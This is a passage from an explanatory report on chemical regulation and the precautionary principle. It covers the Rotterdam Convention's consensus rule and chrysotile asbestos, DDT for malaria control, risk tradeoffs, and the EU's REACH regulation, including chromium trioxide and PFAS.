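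Producers answer that a listing works as a ban in practice, because buyers and banks treat a listed product as tainted. Several Latin American governments say the same of pesticides, complaining that private certification schemes refuse produce grown with listed chemicals. The European Union and campaigners doubt this, and campaigners point out that the main certifiers had already classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous. One group of countries told the 2025 meeting that a study had found no conclusive evidence that listing affects the price of pesticides or trade in them. This does not prove that there is no effect, and chrysotile might differ from pesticides. But because listing requires consensus, objectors can block it without proving their losses, while proposers have to get evidence of the hazard through an expert committee.

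The last argument against listing is that it imposes the rules of rich countries on poor ones. This is partly true, since most of the governments that sent the committee documents on chrysotile were wealthy, with Chile a partial exception. Brazil has also complained that the committee recommends chemicals on the strength of national bans that "clearly lack in quality", and wants more help for developing countries that prepare them. But the countries that asked for chrysotile to be listed in 2025 included Tanzania, Ethiopia, Senegal, Burundi, Liberia and Vanuatu, which are among the countries the treaty is meant to help because they have little capacity to evaluate a material themselves.

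Nepal's experience shows why countries might want chrysotile listed. In IPEN's *Interventions at BRS COP 2022* (2022), a Nepalese campaigner said that her country had banned almost all uses of asbestos in 2015 but that exporters were still sending it. A national ban is difficult to enforce without help from the exporting country. Listing chrysotile would require that help, although she complained that exporters were also ignoring the rules for the types of asbestos already listed.

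### Attempts to change the rule

Twelve African countries made the first serious attempt to change the consensus rule in 2016. They proposed an amendment that would let three-quarters of the members voting add a chemical to Annex III, as the Stockholm Convention allows for its own annexes. The COP began discussing it in 2017 but did not finish, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

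In 2022, Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a less direct approach, which would leave Annex III and its consensus rule alone and add a new Annex VIII. If the committee recommended a chemical and the COP could not agree to list it, the countries that had accepted the amendment could put it in the new annex by a three-quarters vote. An exporter would then need the importing country's explicit consent, a stricter rule than the one for Annex III. According to a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023), the amendment would take effect once three-quarters of the treaty's members had ratified it, and would apply only to those members. Mali later withdrew, but twelve other countries joined, including Colombia, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

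Opponents said that two parallel annexes would confuse customs officers, weaken the standing of Annex III and hurt developing countries. China objected to voting on amendments at all. The Indian Chemical Council, an industry body, said that consensus leads to informed decisions with wider support. Some of the resistance came from people with no wish to protect chrysotile. An American observer warned against a "troubling precedent", although the US government supported listing every chemical on the agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023).

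Nigeria called for a vote, and many delegates spoke for and against holding one, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life*. A three-quarters majority can amend the treaty but cannot add a chemical to Annex III. Union Aid Abroad-APHEDA's *Rotterdam Convention reform campaign gets close in Geneva* (2023) reports that 92 countries, or 70%, supported the proposal. If those figures are right, about 131 countries voted, and the proposal fell seven votes short of the 99 it needed.

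In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed a change in the other direction, under which the COP would close any item it had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings and take it off the agenda. A government could then have blocked a listing permanently by holding out for three meetings, and chrysotile would have come off the agenda in 2011. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness, but the European Union and others opposed it. The parties agreed on measures such as online training for members of the review committee, which had already finished its work on chrysotile.

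### What would help

The easiest remedy would be to require anyone who submits a study, or speaks at a meeting as an observer, to disclose who paid for it. This would be most useful when the speaker's interest is not obvious, such as when an organization claims to represent workers. It would help less with the Chrysotile Association, whose interest is clear from its name, and would have no effect on a government that knows the evidence and objects anyway.

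Rules on conflicts of interest would bar people with a financial stake from sitting on a review committee, or from taking part in decisions about particular chemicals. These rules are worthwhile because a committee that can reject or defer a proposal is an obvious target for industry. But they would not have helped with chrysotile, because the Chemical Review Committee recommended listing it at the first opportunity and the obstruction came from the COP, where governments are expected to defend national interests. A rule that disqualified producing countries from voting there would eventually disqualify much of the membership.

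Such rules also have to let industry supply evidence, since companies often know things that nobody else does, though they can also be wrong about them. When the Stockholm committee reviewed the plastic additive UV-328, the airline industry said it was already moving to alternatives. After the listing, UV-328 was found in nearly 4,000 aircraft, so the parties reopened the listing. The sensible course is to use industry's evidence but check it, and to keep industry out of the decision.

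Allowing votes would do the most to get chrysotile listed. Of the countries that spoke in 2025, 33 favoured listing and seven opposed it. That is 82% in favour before counting the European Union, enough to pass under a three-quarters rule. Countries that stayed silent might have voted differently, so this is only a rough guide. The treatment of the insecticide chlorpyrifos at the same meetings also supports the case for voting. The parties to the Stockholm Convention, who can vote if they cannot reach consensus, listed it. A few days later, many of the same governments could not agree under the Rotterdam Convention to share information about trade in it.

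Some objections can be overcome without a vote. In 2025 the parties listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a formulation of fenthion, after about ten years of deadlock. Countries that used the pesticides had opposed the listings, in fenthion's case because they were worried about controlling a bird that destroys crops. The secretariat had held a webinar on other ways to control the bird, and one observer wondered whether this kind of support had changed their minds. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, producing countries are holding up nearly all of the eight chemicals still in dispute. Help with alternatives offers these countries little, because they stand to lose their market.

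Voting carries a risk in a treaty that depends on exporters to comply. Russia and Kazakhstan would have to stop shipments that an importing country had refused, and governments that lost a vote might comply poorly or leave the treaty. Under the Annex VIII proposal, they could have avoided the obligation without leaving, by declining to ratify it. Importers would still have gained, because exporters in the countries that ratified would have needed their consent, and producers could no longer have told buyers that the parties had found no grounds for listing chrysotile. Chrysotile is on the agenda again for the next COP, in 2027, and the consensus rule still applies.

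## DDT and malaria: when a ban carries risks of its own

Listing chrysotile would have put few people's health at risk, since countries that wanted the material could have kept buying it. DDT was a harder case. It lasts for years in the environment, builds up in the fat of people and animals, and harms wildlife. But when health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, it kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The governments negotiating the Stockholm Convention therefore had to consider that a ban might lead to more deaths from malaria.

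### The allowance for disease control

Many countries had restricted DDT since the 1970s, so the negotiators disagreed mainly about malaria. The World Wildlife Fund had campaigned for a worldwide phase-out by 2007. Roberts and Tren (2010), who have long argued for using DDT, report in *DDT in Malaria Control* that hundreds of people in malaria control signed a petition against eliminating it. As a compromise, the governments ended farm use but put DDT in Annex B, for restricted chemicals, and allowed countries to make and use it against insects that spread disease.

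Under the treaty text available from the Centre for International Law, a country that wants to use DDT must notify the secretariat, which lists the country in a public register. The country must follow the World Health Organization's guidelines and may spray only when "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available". Every three years it reports how much it used and why. The COP must review the continued need for DDT at least every three years. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Evaluation*, in practice it does so at every meeting, after an expert group reports.

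A country can register to use DDT without anyone's approval, and it judges for itself whether it can afford the alternatives. Unlike the exemptions for endosulfan, the allowance has no expiry date. If the parties cannot agree, spraying continues, so the burden of proof falls mostly on those who want to end it. The annex also requires that substitutes pose less risk to health and the environment than DDT, suit local conditions and be supported by monitoring data.

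According to the campaign group Africa Fighting Malaria, the European Union pressed in 2011 for a timeline for phasing out DDT, which the African countries and India rejected. In *DDT Paradox*, Tren and Roberts (2011) accused the secretariat of exceeding its powers by promoting 2020 as the end date for production. They were right that the treaty contains no deadline.

The COP has instead narrowed the allowance through its reviews. The Stockholm Convention's *COP Decisions on DDT* records that in 2005 the parties concluded that countries using DDT might need to continue until they had suitable alternatives. By 2015 they accepted the need only "in specific settings", and in 2025 only in "a few specific settings". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many countries, particularly in Africa, told the 2025 meeting they still needed DDT and could not give it up that year.

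Countries sprayed up to 6,170 tonnes of DDT in 2008 but only 369 tonnes in 2023, when India, South Africa and Zimbabwe were the only users left, according to van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues in *DDT* (2025). India, by far the largest user and the only remaining producer, said it would stop spraying in April 2025 but keep making DDT for export. Of the 21 countries that have joined the DDT register since 2004, 13 remain, some only to keep the insecticide available for emergencies.

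The allowance was still in force at the end of 2026. Countries in the register were invited to Geneva that May to discuss phase-out plans, according to the Stockholm Convention's *4th meeting of the Intersessional Process of consultations on DDT (IP4)*. The convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* scheduled the next expert assessment for September, and the COP will review the need for DDT again in 2027.

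Cost is the main remaining obstacle to replacing DDT. Van den Berg and colleagues estimate that spraying with the newest insecticides costs about 16% to 24% more per person protected than spraying with DDT. A programme that protects 100,000 people with DDT could protect only about 80,000 to 86,000 with the newest insecticides on the same budget. This assumes that the insecticides work equally well, which is no longer true where mosquitoes have become resistant to DDT. Pyrethroids, an older class of insecticide, are cheaper than DDT, but resistance to them is widespread in Africa.

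### Did precaution over DDT cost lives?

Critics of environmental regulation often claim that Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) frightened governments into banning DDT, and that millions of people in poor countries died of malaria as a result.

DDT saved a great many lives, and a worldwide ban in the years after 1955 would have been a disaster. The World Health Organization launched a global eradication programme that year, and India's malaria cases fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years, according to *Global Fight against Malaria*, a history of malaria control.

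No ban prevented the use of DDT against malaria when the disease returned in the 1960s and 1970s. The global eradication programme ended in 1969, three years before the United States prohibited most uses of DDT, and the American ban exempted public health uses and exports. India never stopped spraying, yet malaria returned there and passed six million reported cases in 1976. Sri Lanka stopped in 1964 because it had found only 17 cases the year before and saw no reason to keep paying for the programme. It had a severe epidemic a few years later.

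Mosquitoes' resistance to DDT was a bigger problem for malaria control than regulation. DDT was so effective against farm and household pests that people used it widely, and mosquitoes in Greece were resistant by 1951, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*. Restricting its use on farms therefore probably helped malaria control by keeping DDT effective for longer. Van den Berg and colleagues cite resistance as a major reason countries later gave it up, as Ethiopia did in 2009. Roberts and Tren argue that DDT, unlike any other insecticide, also repels mosquitoes from houses. If so, it may still be useful where mosquitoes survive contact with it, but health authorities that found strong resistance have generally switched to other insecticides anyway.

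The critics' best evidence comes from South Africa, which replaced DDT with pyrethroids in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito species that DDT had driven out of the country then returned, resistant to pyrethroids. Reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, and several hundred people died that year. The authorities brought DDT back in 2000, and cases fell sharply. DDT was not the only reason, because the worst-hit province also replaced the standard malaria drug in 2001 after the disease had become resistant to it, but withdrawing DDT very probably led to deaths.

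There may have been other cases. According to *The Pine River Statement*, a review of DDT's effects on health, aid agencies were reluctant to pay for DDT for years, and the World Health Organization and the American aid agency endorsed indoor spraying only in 2006. A Ugandan court halted a spraying campaign in 2008 and later lifted the order, but Uganda did not resume spraying. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths that such decisions caused. There is evidence of serious local mistakes, but not that the ban, which never covered malaria control, caused millions of deaths.

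The European Environment Agency includes DDT among its case studies of hazards that authorities were slow to act on. Governments let farmers spread DDT for too long, and some of them then withdrew it from malaria control too early.

### The paralysis objection

South Africa's experience illustrates a general argument against precaution, which the American law professor Cass Sunstein made famous in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Applied to DDT, it runs as follows:

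1. Suppose the precautionary principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, unless someone has shown that it is safe.
2. Spraying DDT might harm children and wildlife, and nobody can show that it won't. The principle forbids spraying.
3. Stopping might let malaria spread, and nobody can show that it won't. The principle forbids stopping.
4. Switching to another insecticide might do harm too, especially as scientists know much less about the newer ones. The principle forbids switching.
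5. The government has to do one of these things, so it cannot obey the principle.

Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they notice only some of the risks. They fear hazards that come easily to mind, care more about losses than missed benefits, and tend to assume that nature is benign. An American reading *Silent Spring* in 1962 could easily picture dead birds but was less likely to think of malaria, which had disappeared from the United States a decade earlier.

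A defender could reject step 3 by arguing that the principle applies only to activities, and that not spraying is not an activity. The *Wingspread Statement* is worded in roughly this way. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because the principle would then give no weight to malaria deaths after a ban. Cancelling an established health programme also seems to be an activity.

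### Risks on the other side, and harmful substitutes

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener had already given a more practical account of the problem in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the measure creates or increases. They ask whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The examples here are for restrictions on DDT.

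| Tradeoff | Type of harm | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | The replacement insecticide poisons the same households |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The same households get malaria |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Consumers take in less pesticide, but farm workers are exposed to more |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Arctic communities take in less DDT, but villagers in Africa get malaria |

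A government cannot judge DDT by its total harm alone, because who is harmed matters just as much. A household might reasonably accept some exposure in exchange for protection from malaria, but an Arctic community that eats contaminated seal meat gets nothing in return.

Risk transfer happened in American farming when many growers replaced DDT with parathion, which breaks down quickly but is far more poisonous to the people who handle it. A better-documented case occurred in California in the 1990s, when manufacturers of brake-cleaning sprays replaced chlorinated solvents, which regulators were restricting, with mixtures that contained hexane. Health officials then found car mechanics with nerve damage in their hands and feet. Doctors had known since the 1960s that hexane could cause this, so the manufacturers could have avoided the mistake by comparing the known hazards of the old and new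 products.

### Testing the replies

One reply is to limit the principle to serious or irreversible harm. This works when the harms on the two sides are unequal, for example when a chemical might contaminate groundwater for a century and a ban would only make some packaging more expensive. It does not work for DDT, because death from malaria is as serious and irreversible as any harm DDT might do. Sunstein himself accepts a precautionary rule for catastrophes, but he still wants regulators to consider the costs and risks of the precautions.

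In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, the Swedish philosophers and risk researchers Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) defend the principle more broadly. They answer the complaints that it is ill-defined, absolutist, likely to increase risk, a mere value judgement and unscientific.

They largely concede that the precautionary principle is ill-defined, but think users can fix this by specifying which hazards it covers, how much evidence triggers it, what measures it calls for and whether those measures are compulsory. Their answers to the last two charges are convincing. Any rule about how much evidence to require before acting involves a value judgement, even a rule that demands full scientific proof. A precautionary regulator can also interpret the evidence exactly as other scientists do but act on less of it.

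The charge of absolutism is closest to the paralysis objection. Some defenders of the principle note that if any conceivable harm counts, the principle forbids both taking tomorrow off work, because this might somehow start a world war, and not taking it off. They reply that nobody should apply the principle without some evidence of a hazard. They would also let regulators ignore risks below a very low probability, such as a food additive with one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of causing cancer over a lifetime.

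With DDT, both spraying and stopping carry real risks. The World Health Organization found that spraying in some areas exposed people, especially unborn children, breastfed infants and spray workers, to more DDT than the level of potential concern. The Pine River review found growing evidence that DDT may be associated with breast cancer, diabetes and impaired development in children. The evidence that malaria kills is much stronger. A regulator who required conclusive evidence would therefore allow spraying, while one who acted on reasonable suspicion would find grounds to forbid both spraying and stopping. An evidence threshold can settle the choice only if the evidence on malaria meets it and the evidence on DDT's harms does not.

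Sandin and colleagues attribute the charge of increased risk to looking at a problem too narrowly, which can mislead people who use any decision rule. A regulator who considers only crop pests will make poor decisions about pesticides even with a careful cost-benefit analysis. They recommend applying the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves. This is good advice, but it brings back the paralysis objection, because steps 3 and 4 apply the principle in the same way. The advice helps only if the regulator also has a way to choose between two risky options.

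In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, which he breaks down into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

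The rule "prohibit whatever there is good reason to think may cause serious harm" cannot justify a complete ban on DDT, because there is good reason to think that such a ban would spread malaria. The rule can justify a ban on farm use if farmers have tolerable substitutes, since that ban would cause no comparable harm. Governments agreed to something very close to this in the Stockholm Convention.

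The rule doesn't settle whether to spray indoors, because it counts against both spraying and stopping. Steel would then adjust the rule, for example by requiring stronger evidence or calling for a milder measure, until its recommendations are consistent. A rule of "reduce exposure as far as disease control allows" would pass this test, but so might rules that lead to different policies. Someone would still have to decide how much malaria risk to accept for a given reduction in DDT. Steel's requirements rule out bad uses of the precautionary principle more reliably than they identify the best policy.

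### Which versions survive

A precautionary rule cannot forbid every option with an uncertain risk, because a ban can carry uncertain risks too. A rule that ignores the harm done by precautions is also a poor general guide, since following it will sometimes lead to the more dangerous choice. A reversed burden of proof can still be sensible for products that people can easily do without, because banning them carries little risk. It would have been a bad rule for DDT in malaria control, because spraying would have had to stop while its supporters tried to prove it safe.

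The objection that a ban carries risks of its own does not undermine the Rio principle, which Sandin and colleagues call an "argumentative" version of the precautionary principle. The Rio principle only removes an excuse for delay, so governments can still weigh the risks of a ban. The objection also fails against the Stockholm Convention's clause on scientific certainty, because the parties consider costs and alternatives before they decide. It fails against the threshold formula too, provided that deaths from malaria are included among the harms of listing.

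### How common are false alarms?

If precaution regularly led governments to control harmless things, that would be a strong reason to be wary of even its milder versions. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the evidence in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. The chapter builds on a 2007 study whose researchers searched the science and policy literature for alleged false alarms and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 cases and checked whether a government had regulated the supposed hazard and whether later evidence had cleared it.

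Only four cases, or about 5%, passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, and measures against southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In the other cases, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, no regulation had followed the alarm, or the complaint was about a tradeoff between risks.

This is good evidence that critics have exaggerated, because they had every reason to collect convincing examples and nearly all of those examples failed. But the 5% figure comes from a list of complaints, so it does not measure how often precautionary decisions turn out to be false alarms. To estimate that, researchers would have to start with a list of the decisions themselves. A list of complaints would also omit harmless products abandoned by companies that could not afford to prove them safe.

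The number of false alarms also depends on how reviewers treat unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner did not count a case as a false alarm while serious doubt remained, which in effect put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that an alarm was false. Some false alarms may therefore never be counted. A reviewer who instead required proof of harm would have counted more false alarms.

In the same report, by contrast, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* overstates the case for precaution. It cites the 88 histories to illustrate the value of precaution in reducing harm and costs to society, but finding few false alarms among them does not show how much harm precaution prevented. The report's case studies are not a representative sample either, since only five of the 34 describe precautionary action and most of the others concern hazards on which governments acted late.

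The count also leaves out mistakes like South Africa's withdrawal of DDT in 1996, where a government is right that a chemical is hazardous but does more harm by banning it. Because the hazard is real, such a ban is not a false alarm, and Hansen and Tickner put tradeoffs between risks in a separate category.

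## REACH: chemicals that may not be sold without safety data

Governments have acted late on many hazardous chemicals partly because the law rarely required anyone to test a chemical before selling it. The European Union (EU) changed this in 2006 with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It covers most chemicals that companies make or import in quantity, and is probably the largest attempt so far to make companies supply the evidence. More than 20,000 substances now have safety dossiers, but many of the dossiers are poor. For most substances, the authorities still have to prove a risk before banning them.

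### Why the EU changed the rules

From 1981 until REACH, European law required companies to test new chemicals, starting at very small quantities, but exempted about 100,000 older ones, which made up some 99% of the volume on the market. Under a 1993 regulation, national authorities rather than companies assessed the risks of the older chemicals. They chose 141 for priority treatment and often took years to assess each one. An official who suspected one of the others usually could not get it tested, because authorities needed some sign of a risk before they could demand the tests that might reveal it.

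The exemption also favoured old products over safer replacements. A company that invented a less toxic solvent had to pay for tests, while a competitor selling an old one did not. Any rule that reverses the burden of proof only for new products has this drawback.

REACH ended the exemption. Article 1, as amended by the European Union (2009), makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their chemicals "do not adversely affect human health or the environment", and describes the law as "underpinned by the precautionary principle". On its own, Article 1 comes close to the *Wingspread Statement*, but the procedures in the rest of the law require less and place the burden of proof differently.

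| Procedure | Who carries the burden | What they must show | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Manufacturer or importer | What the substance does and how to use it safely | No sales until the company registers |
| Authorisation | Company that wants to keep using a listed substance | That it controls the risk, or that the benefits are greater and no suitable alternative exists | Use continues if the company applied in time |
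| Restriction | Authorities | An unacceptable risk | Use continues |

Chromium trioxide has been through the first two procedures and is now in the third. Factories use it to plate metal parts with chrome, and it causes lung cancer in workers who inhale it.

### Registration: a duty to supply data

The European Union's article *No data, no market* (2006) bars companies from making a substance in the EU or putting it on the market unless they have registered it. The duty starts at one tonne a year for each company. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, from basic properties and short-term toxicity to long-term studies of effects such as damage to fertility. From 10 tonnes, the company must also explain how people can use the substance safely. Companies that sell the same substance file jointly and share the cost of the tests. Older chemicals had registration deadlines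 in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with known carcinogens such as chromium trioxide due first.

Registering chromium trioxide was fairly simple because decades of research on exposed workers had already established the hazard. A company does not have to show that a substance is safe to register it, so it can register a carcinogen and keep selling it as long as it describes the danger and the precautions. Registration therefore makes companies supply the evidence, but anyone who wants a chemical restricted must still make the case for it. It is also much weaker than the reverse list for ocean dumping, because a company can add a chemical to the REACH register by filing a complete dossier, while governments must agree to any addition to the dumping list.

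### Authorisation: a duty to justify continued use

Authorisation puts the duty to persuade on companies too, but only for substances that the authorities have picked out:

1. The authorities identify a "substance of very high concern" from its properties, for example that it causes cancer or persists and accumulates in the environment. They do not have to show how many people it harms.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adds the substance to an annex with a date after which nobody may use it without permission.
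3. A company that wants to continue applies for a particular use. If the substance has no known safe dose, the company must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.
4. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) give their opinions, on risks and on costs and alternatives. The Commission then decides, and any permission comes up for review after a set period.

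At step 3, an applicant whose evidence falls short should lose. The Commission did not always apply the rule this way. In 2016 it let a company keep selling two lead chromate pigments, which Hunter (2021), in *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, describes as ingredients of old-fashioned road-marking paint. It did so on the condition that customers send ECHA information on alternatives and "detailed proof of the need" for the pigments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021). In effect, the Commission gave permission before it had the proof. Sweden sued, and the EU courts annulled the authorisation. If real doubt remains about whether an alternative exists, the applicant has not met its burden, and the Commission cannot fix that by adding conditions.

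The permit for chromium trioxide had similar problems. Companies needed permission to use it from September 2017, but those that had applied in time could carry on until the Commission decided. The Commission did not decide on one large application, covering many users, until December 2020. The European Parliament challenged the decision, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of it. According to a European Commission note on the judgment, the court kept the annulled parts in force until 20 April 2024 at the latest. The law formally prohibited unapproved use, but the default during the procedure favoured the applicants, so they gained more than six years from an application that turned out to be inadequate.

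Hunter, writing for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of campaign groups, reports that by early 2021 the Commission had refused only a few of almost 200 applications. Authorisation may still have had an effect, since companies with a weak case may have switched to another substance instead of applying. But the low refusal rate and the court cases together suggest that the Commission applied a lower standard of proof than the law required.

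The number of applications to use chromium trioxide and related substances also overwhelmed ECHA's committees, according to *European Commission (EC) Advanced Restriction of Chromium(VI) Substances under REACH Regulation*, a summary of the Commission's explanation by the consultancy Freyr Solutions. In 2023 the European Commission told ECHA that the existing approach was "no longer appropriate to control the risk" and asked it to prepare a restriction. The permits continued in the meantime, and in April 2026 the European Commission (2026) partially granted one to a French electroplating company.

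### Restriction: the authorities must prove a risk

A restriction can ban a substance or set conditions on its use. ECHA, acting for the Commission, or a national government must prepare a dossier showing an "unacceptable risk" that calls for action across the EU. ECHA's risk committee examines the hazard and its socio-economic committee examines the costs, much as the Stockholm Convention's review committee considers harm before costs. The substance can still be sold during this process, and the Commission and national governments make the final decision.

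Szombathy (2026) reports in *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* that both committees now support a restriction on chromium trioxide and related substances. The restriction would limit workers' exposure and factories' emissions. The risk committee found too little evidence of a dose below which the substances do not cause tumours, and it wanted stricter conditions than those proposed. The socio-economic committee preferred the more ambitious of two options it considered proportionate, but thought anything stricter would probably cost too much.

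The EU is therefore moving the burden of proof back to the authorities for an undisputed carcinogen. A single set of limits is easier to run than many individual applications, and it might well protect workers sooner. But a plating company that could switch to something safer would no longer have to explain why it hasn't. The Commission gave up on the reversed burden here mainly because REACH made companies submit more evidence than ECHA could judge in time.

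### What the dossiers contained

By the last deadline in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. This was a large improvement on the old system, under which authorities had assessed fewer than 200 of the older chemicals in over a decade. Even from an incomplete dossier, officials can learn who sells a substance, roughly how much they sell and for what uses.

The quality of the dossiers was much less impressive. In 2015 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and its environment agency published a check of about 1,900 dossiers for chemicals sold in amounts above 1,000 tonnes a year. More than half failed at least one of the data requirements examined. The agencies could not assess many of the others without a closer look, because the companies had submitted arguments for skipping the standard tests instead of test results. In 2018 ECHA found important information missing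 from roughly seven in ten of the dossiers it checked in detail.

ECHA's figure overstates the problem, because the agency looks for dossiers likely to have gaps. The German figure is more representative of high-volume chemicals, although a dossier could fail on one point and be sound on the rest. Neither figure shows that the chemicals are dangerous. But people had been using many of these substances for decades, and the companies had years to prepare.

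A company can meet a duty to supply data with poor data because of the order in which ECHA checks it:

1. When a dossier arrives, ECHA checks that it is complete, which means that each required section contains a study or a reason for leaving one out. It does not assess whether the study is any good.
2. The company receives a registration number and can sell the chemical.
3. ECHA later examines a share of the dossiers properly. The legal minimum was 5% until 2020, when the EU raised it to 20%.
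4. If ECHA finds a gap, it drafts a decision requiring the missing test, and the company and national governments comment. If the governments cannot agree unanimously, the Commission decides.
5. The company gets time to do the test, and it can also go to court. Sales normally continue.

Step 4 creates the same difficulty as consensus in the treaty committees. The registration of dimethyl ether, a propellant for aerosol cans, went to the Commission in this way, and the Commission issued its decision in October 2019. Four companies asked the courts to annul the decision and lost in 2023, and their appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union lasted until 2025. The companies may have had reasonable objections, but the dispute over the data continued for more than five years after the decision.

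The incentive to cut corners is easy to calculate. Suppose a study costs €500,000 and ECHA checks one dossier in five. A company that leaves the study out escapes the cost four times in five and otherwise pays for the study later, so its expected cost is 0.2 × €500,000 = €100,000. Let C be the cost of the study, q the chance of a check and P a penalty for getting caught. Doing the study at once is the cheaper choice only if

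q × (C + P) > C

P > C × (1 − q) / q

The penalty would have to exceed €2 million if the chance of a check were 20%, and €9.5 million at the original 5%. Few national authorities impose fines that large for an inadequate dossier. Losing the registration would be a large enough penalty for most products, but REACH gives ECHA no clear power to withdraw one merely because the data are bad.

Some data are poor for a more respectable reason. REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort, so companies are supposed to try other methods first, including read-across from similar chemicals, the method that divided the Stockholm committee over brominated dioxins. A weak read-across argument may be an honest attempt to spare animals, an attempt to save money, or both. Only an expert can tell whether it is good enough. Regulators who ask AI developers for safety evidence will likewise need people able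 to check it.

### PFAS and the limits of "no data, no market"

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and resist heat. They are called "forever chemicals" because they break down extremely slowly. The parties to the Stockholm Convention listed one of them, PFHxS, in 2022. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, found that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, and that the principle of "no data, no market" had largely remained theoretical for them.

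Part of the reason is that registration is limited in scope. Companies sell many PFAS in amounts below the one-tonne threshold, or just above it, where the law requires few tests. Polymers, which include the non-stick coating on pans, do not have to be registered. The EU exempted them to keep the workload manageable. This was understandable for polymers as a whole, but it also exempted some of the most widely used PFAS.

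Restricting PFAS one at a time has not made up for the missing data. The auditors put the average time for a restriction at five years, and found that manufacturers often replace a banned PFAS with another that is already on the market. They count more than 1,400 PFAS in production and use. At that rate, restricting them all would take 7,000 years one after another, or 350 years with twenty procedures running at once.

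In January 2023 authorities from Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, which also applies REACH, proposed restricting the whole group of PFAS. The law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of chemicals covered at around 14,000. The proposal rests mainly on their shared persistence, so the authorities do not have to prove that each one is toxic. ECHA's risk committee accepted the approach in March 2026 and, according to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026), treats any release as potentially harmful. This is a strong assumption for untested chemicals, but it is easier to defend for those that persist, because their pollution is harder to reverse than a mistaken ban.

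The options in the proposal were a full ban, a ban with temporary exemptions, and conditions that would let some uses continue with emission controls. The socio-economic committee supported targeted exemptions in its draft opinion. The risk committee wanted any exemption to come with measures such as site-specific plans, consumer labels and emissions reports. Such exemptions would shift the burden to users, as they did for endosulfan.

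Whole industries may not get a proper hearing, however. Eight sectors, including military equipment, explosives, printing and some medical uses, were added to the proposal after companies commented. ECHA (2026) said that its committees had taken these sectors into account without evaluating them in detail. The National Law Review quotes the agency as saying that a detailed evaluation would have taken "significant time beyond 2026". The Commission will therefore have to decide on them with less evidence. This lack of study could cause some of the sectors to lose an important material if the Commission bans every use that it has not exempted, but it will benefit all eight if the Commission exempts them.

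The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the process formally began, according to the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is expected in early 2027. One drawback of the long wait was that the EU had started no other PFAS restriction since the universal proposal, according to the auditors, although some member states had passed stricter national rules. A narrower proposal, for consumer products with obvious substitutes, would probably have passed sooner, but it would have left the industrial uses for later.

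Enforcement is also weak. According to the auditors' survey, a third of the 27 member states made no specific checks between 2020 and 2025 on whether companies were complying with chemicals law on PFAS. The EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) sets out campaigners' demands that the Commission keep exemptions few and brief and apply the precautionary principle to the remaining uncertainties. Applying the principle in this way would lower the standard of proof for a ban but leave the burden of proof on the authorities.

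### Cost, animal tests and competitiveness

Chemical companies have complained about the cost of REACH since before it passed. When the Commission proposed the law in 2003, it expected direct costs to the chemical industry of about €2.3 billion over 11 years, and total costs of up to €5.2 billion including the companies that use the chemicals. It estimated the possible health benefits at around €50 billion over 30 years, an illustrative figure based on assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause. If the true benefit is either €50 billion or nothing, the law is worth its highest estimated cost when the chance of the benefit is above 5.2/50, or about 10%. That threshold is low, but data do not prevent disease by themselves. If poor dossiers or slow restrictions reduce the benefit to a fifth, the threshold rises to about 52%.

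The costs also fall more heavily on small companies, which cannot spread the price of a study over thousands of tonnes. Data sharing and lighter requirements at low volumes help, but those lighter requirements are also part of the reason so little is known about many PFAS.

Opponents of animal testing had a serious objection too. In 2009 the toxicologists Costanza Rovida and Thomas Hartung estimated that REACH could require 54 million animals. ECHA thought that about nine million was more realistic. Companies' heavy use of read-across has kept the number down but has somewhat lowered the quality of the dossiers. Demands for fewer animal tests will often conflict with demands for more reliable data. Better laboratory and computer methods would ease this conflict once regulators trusted them.

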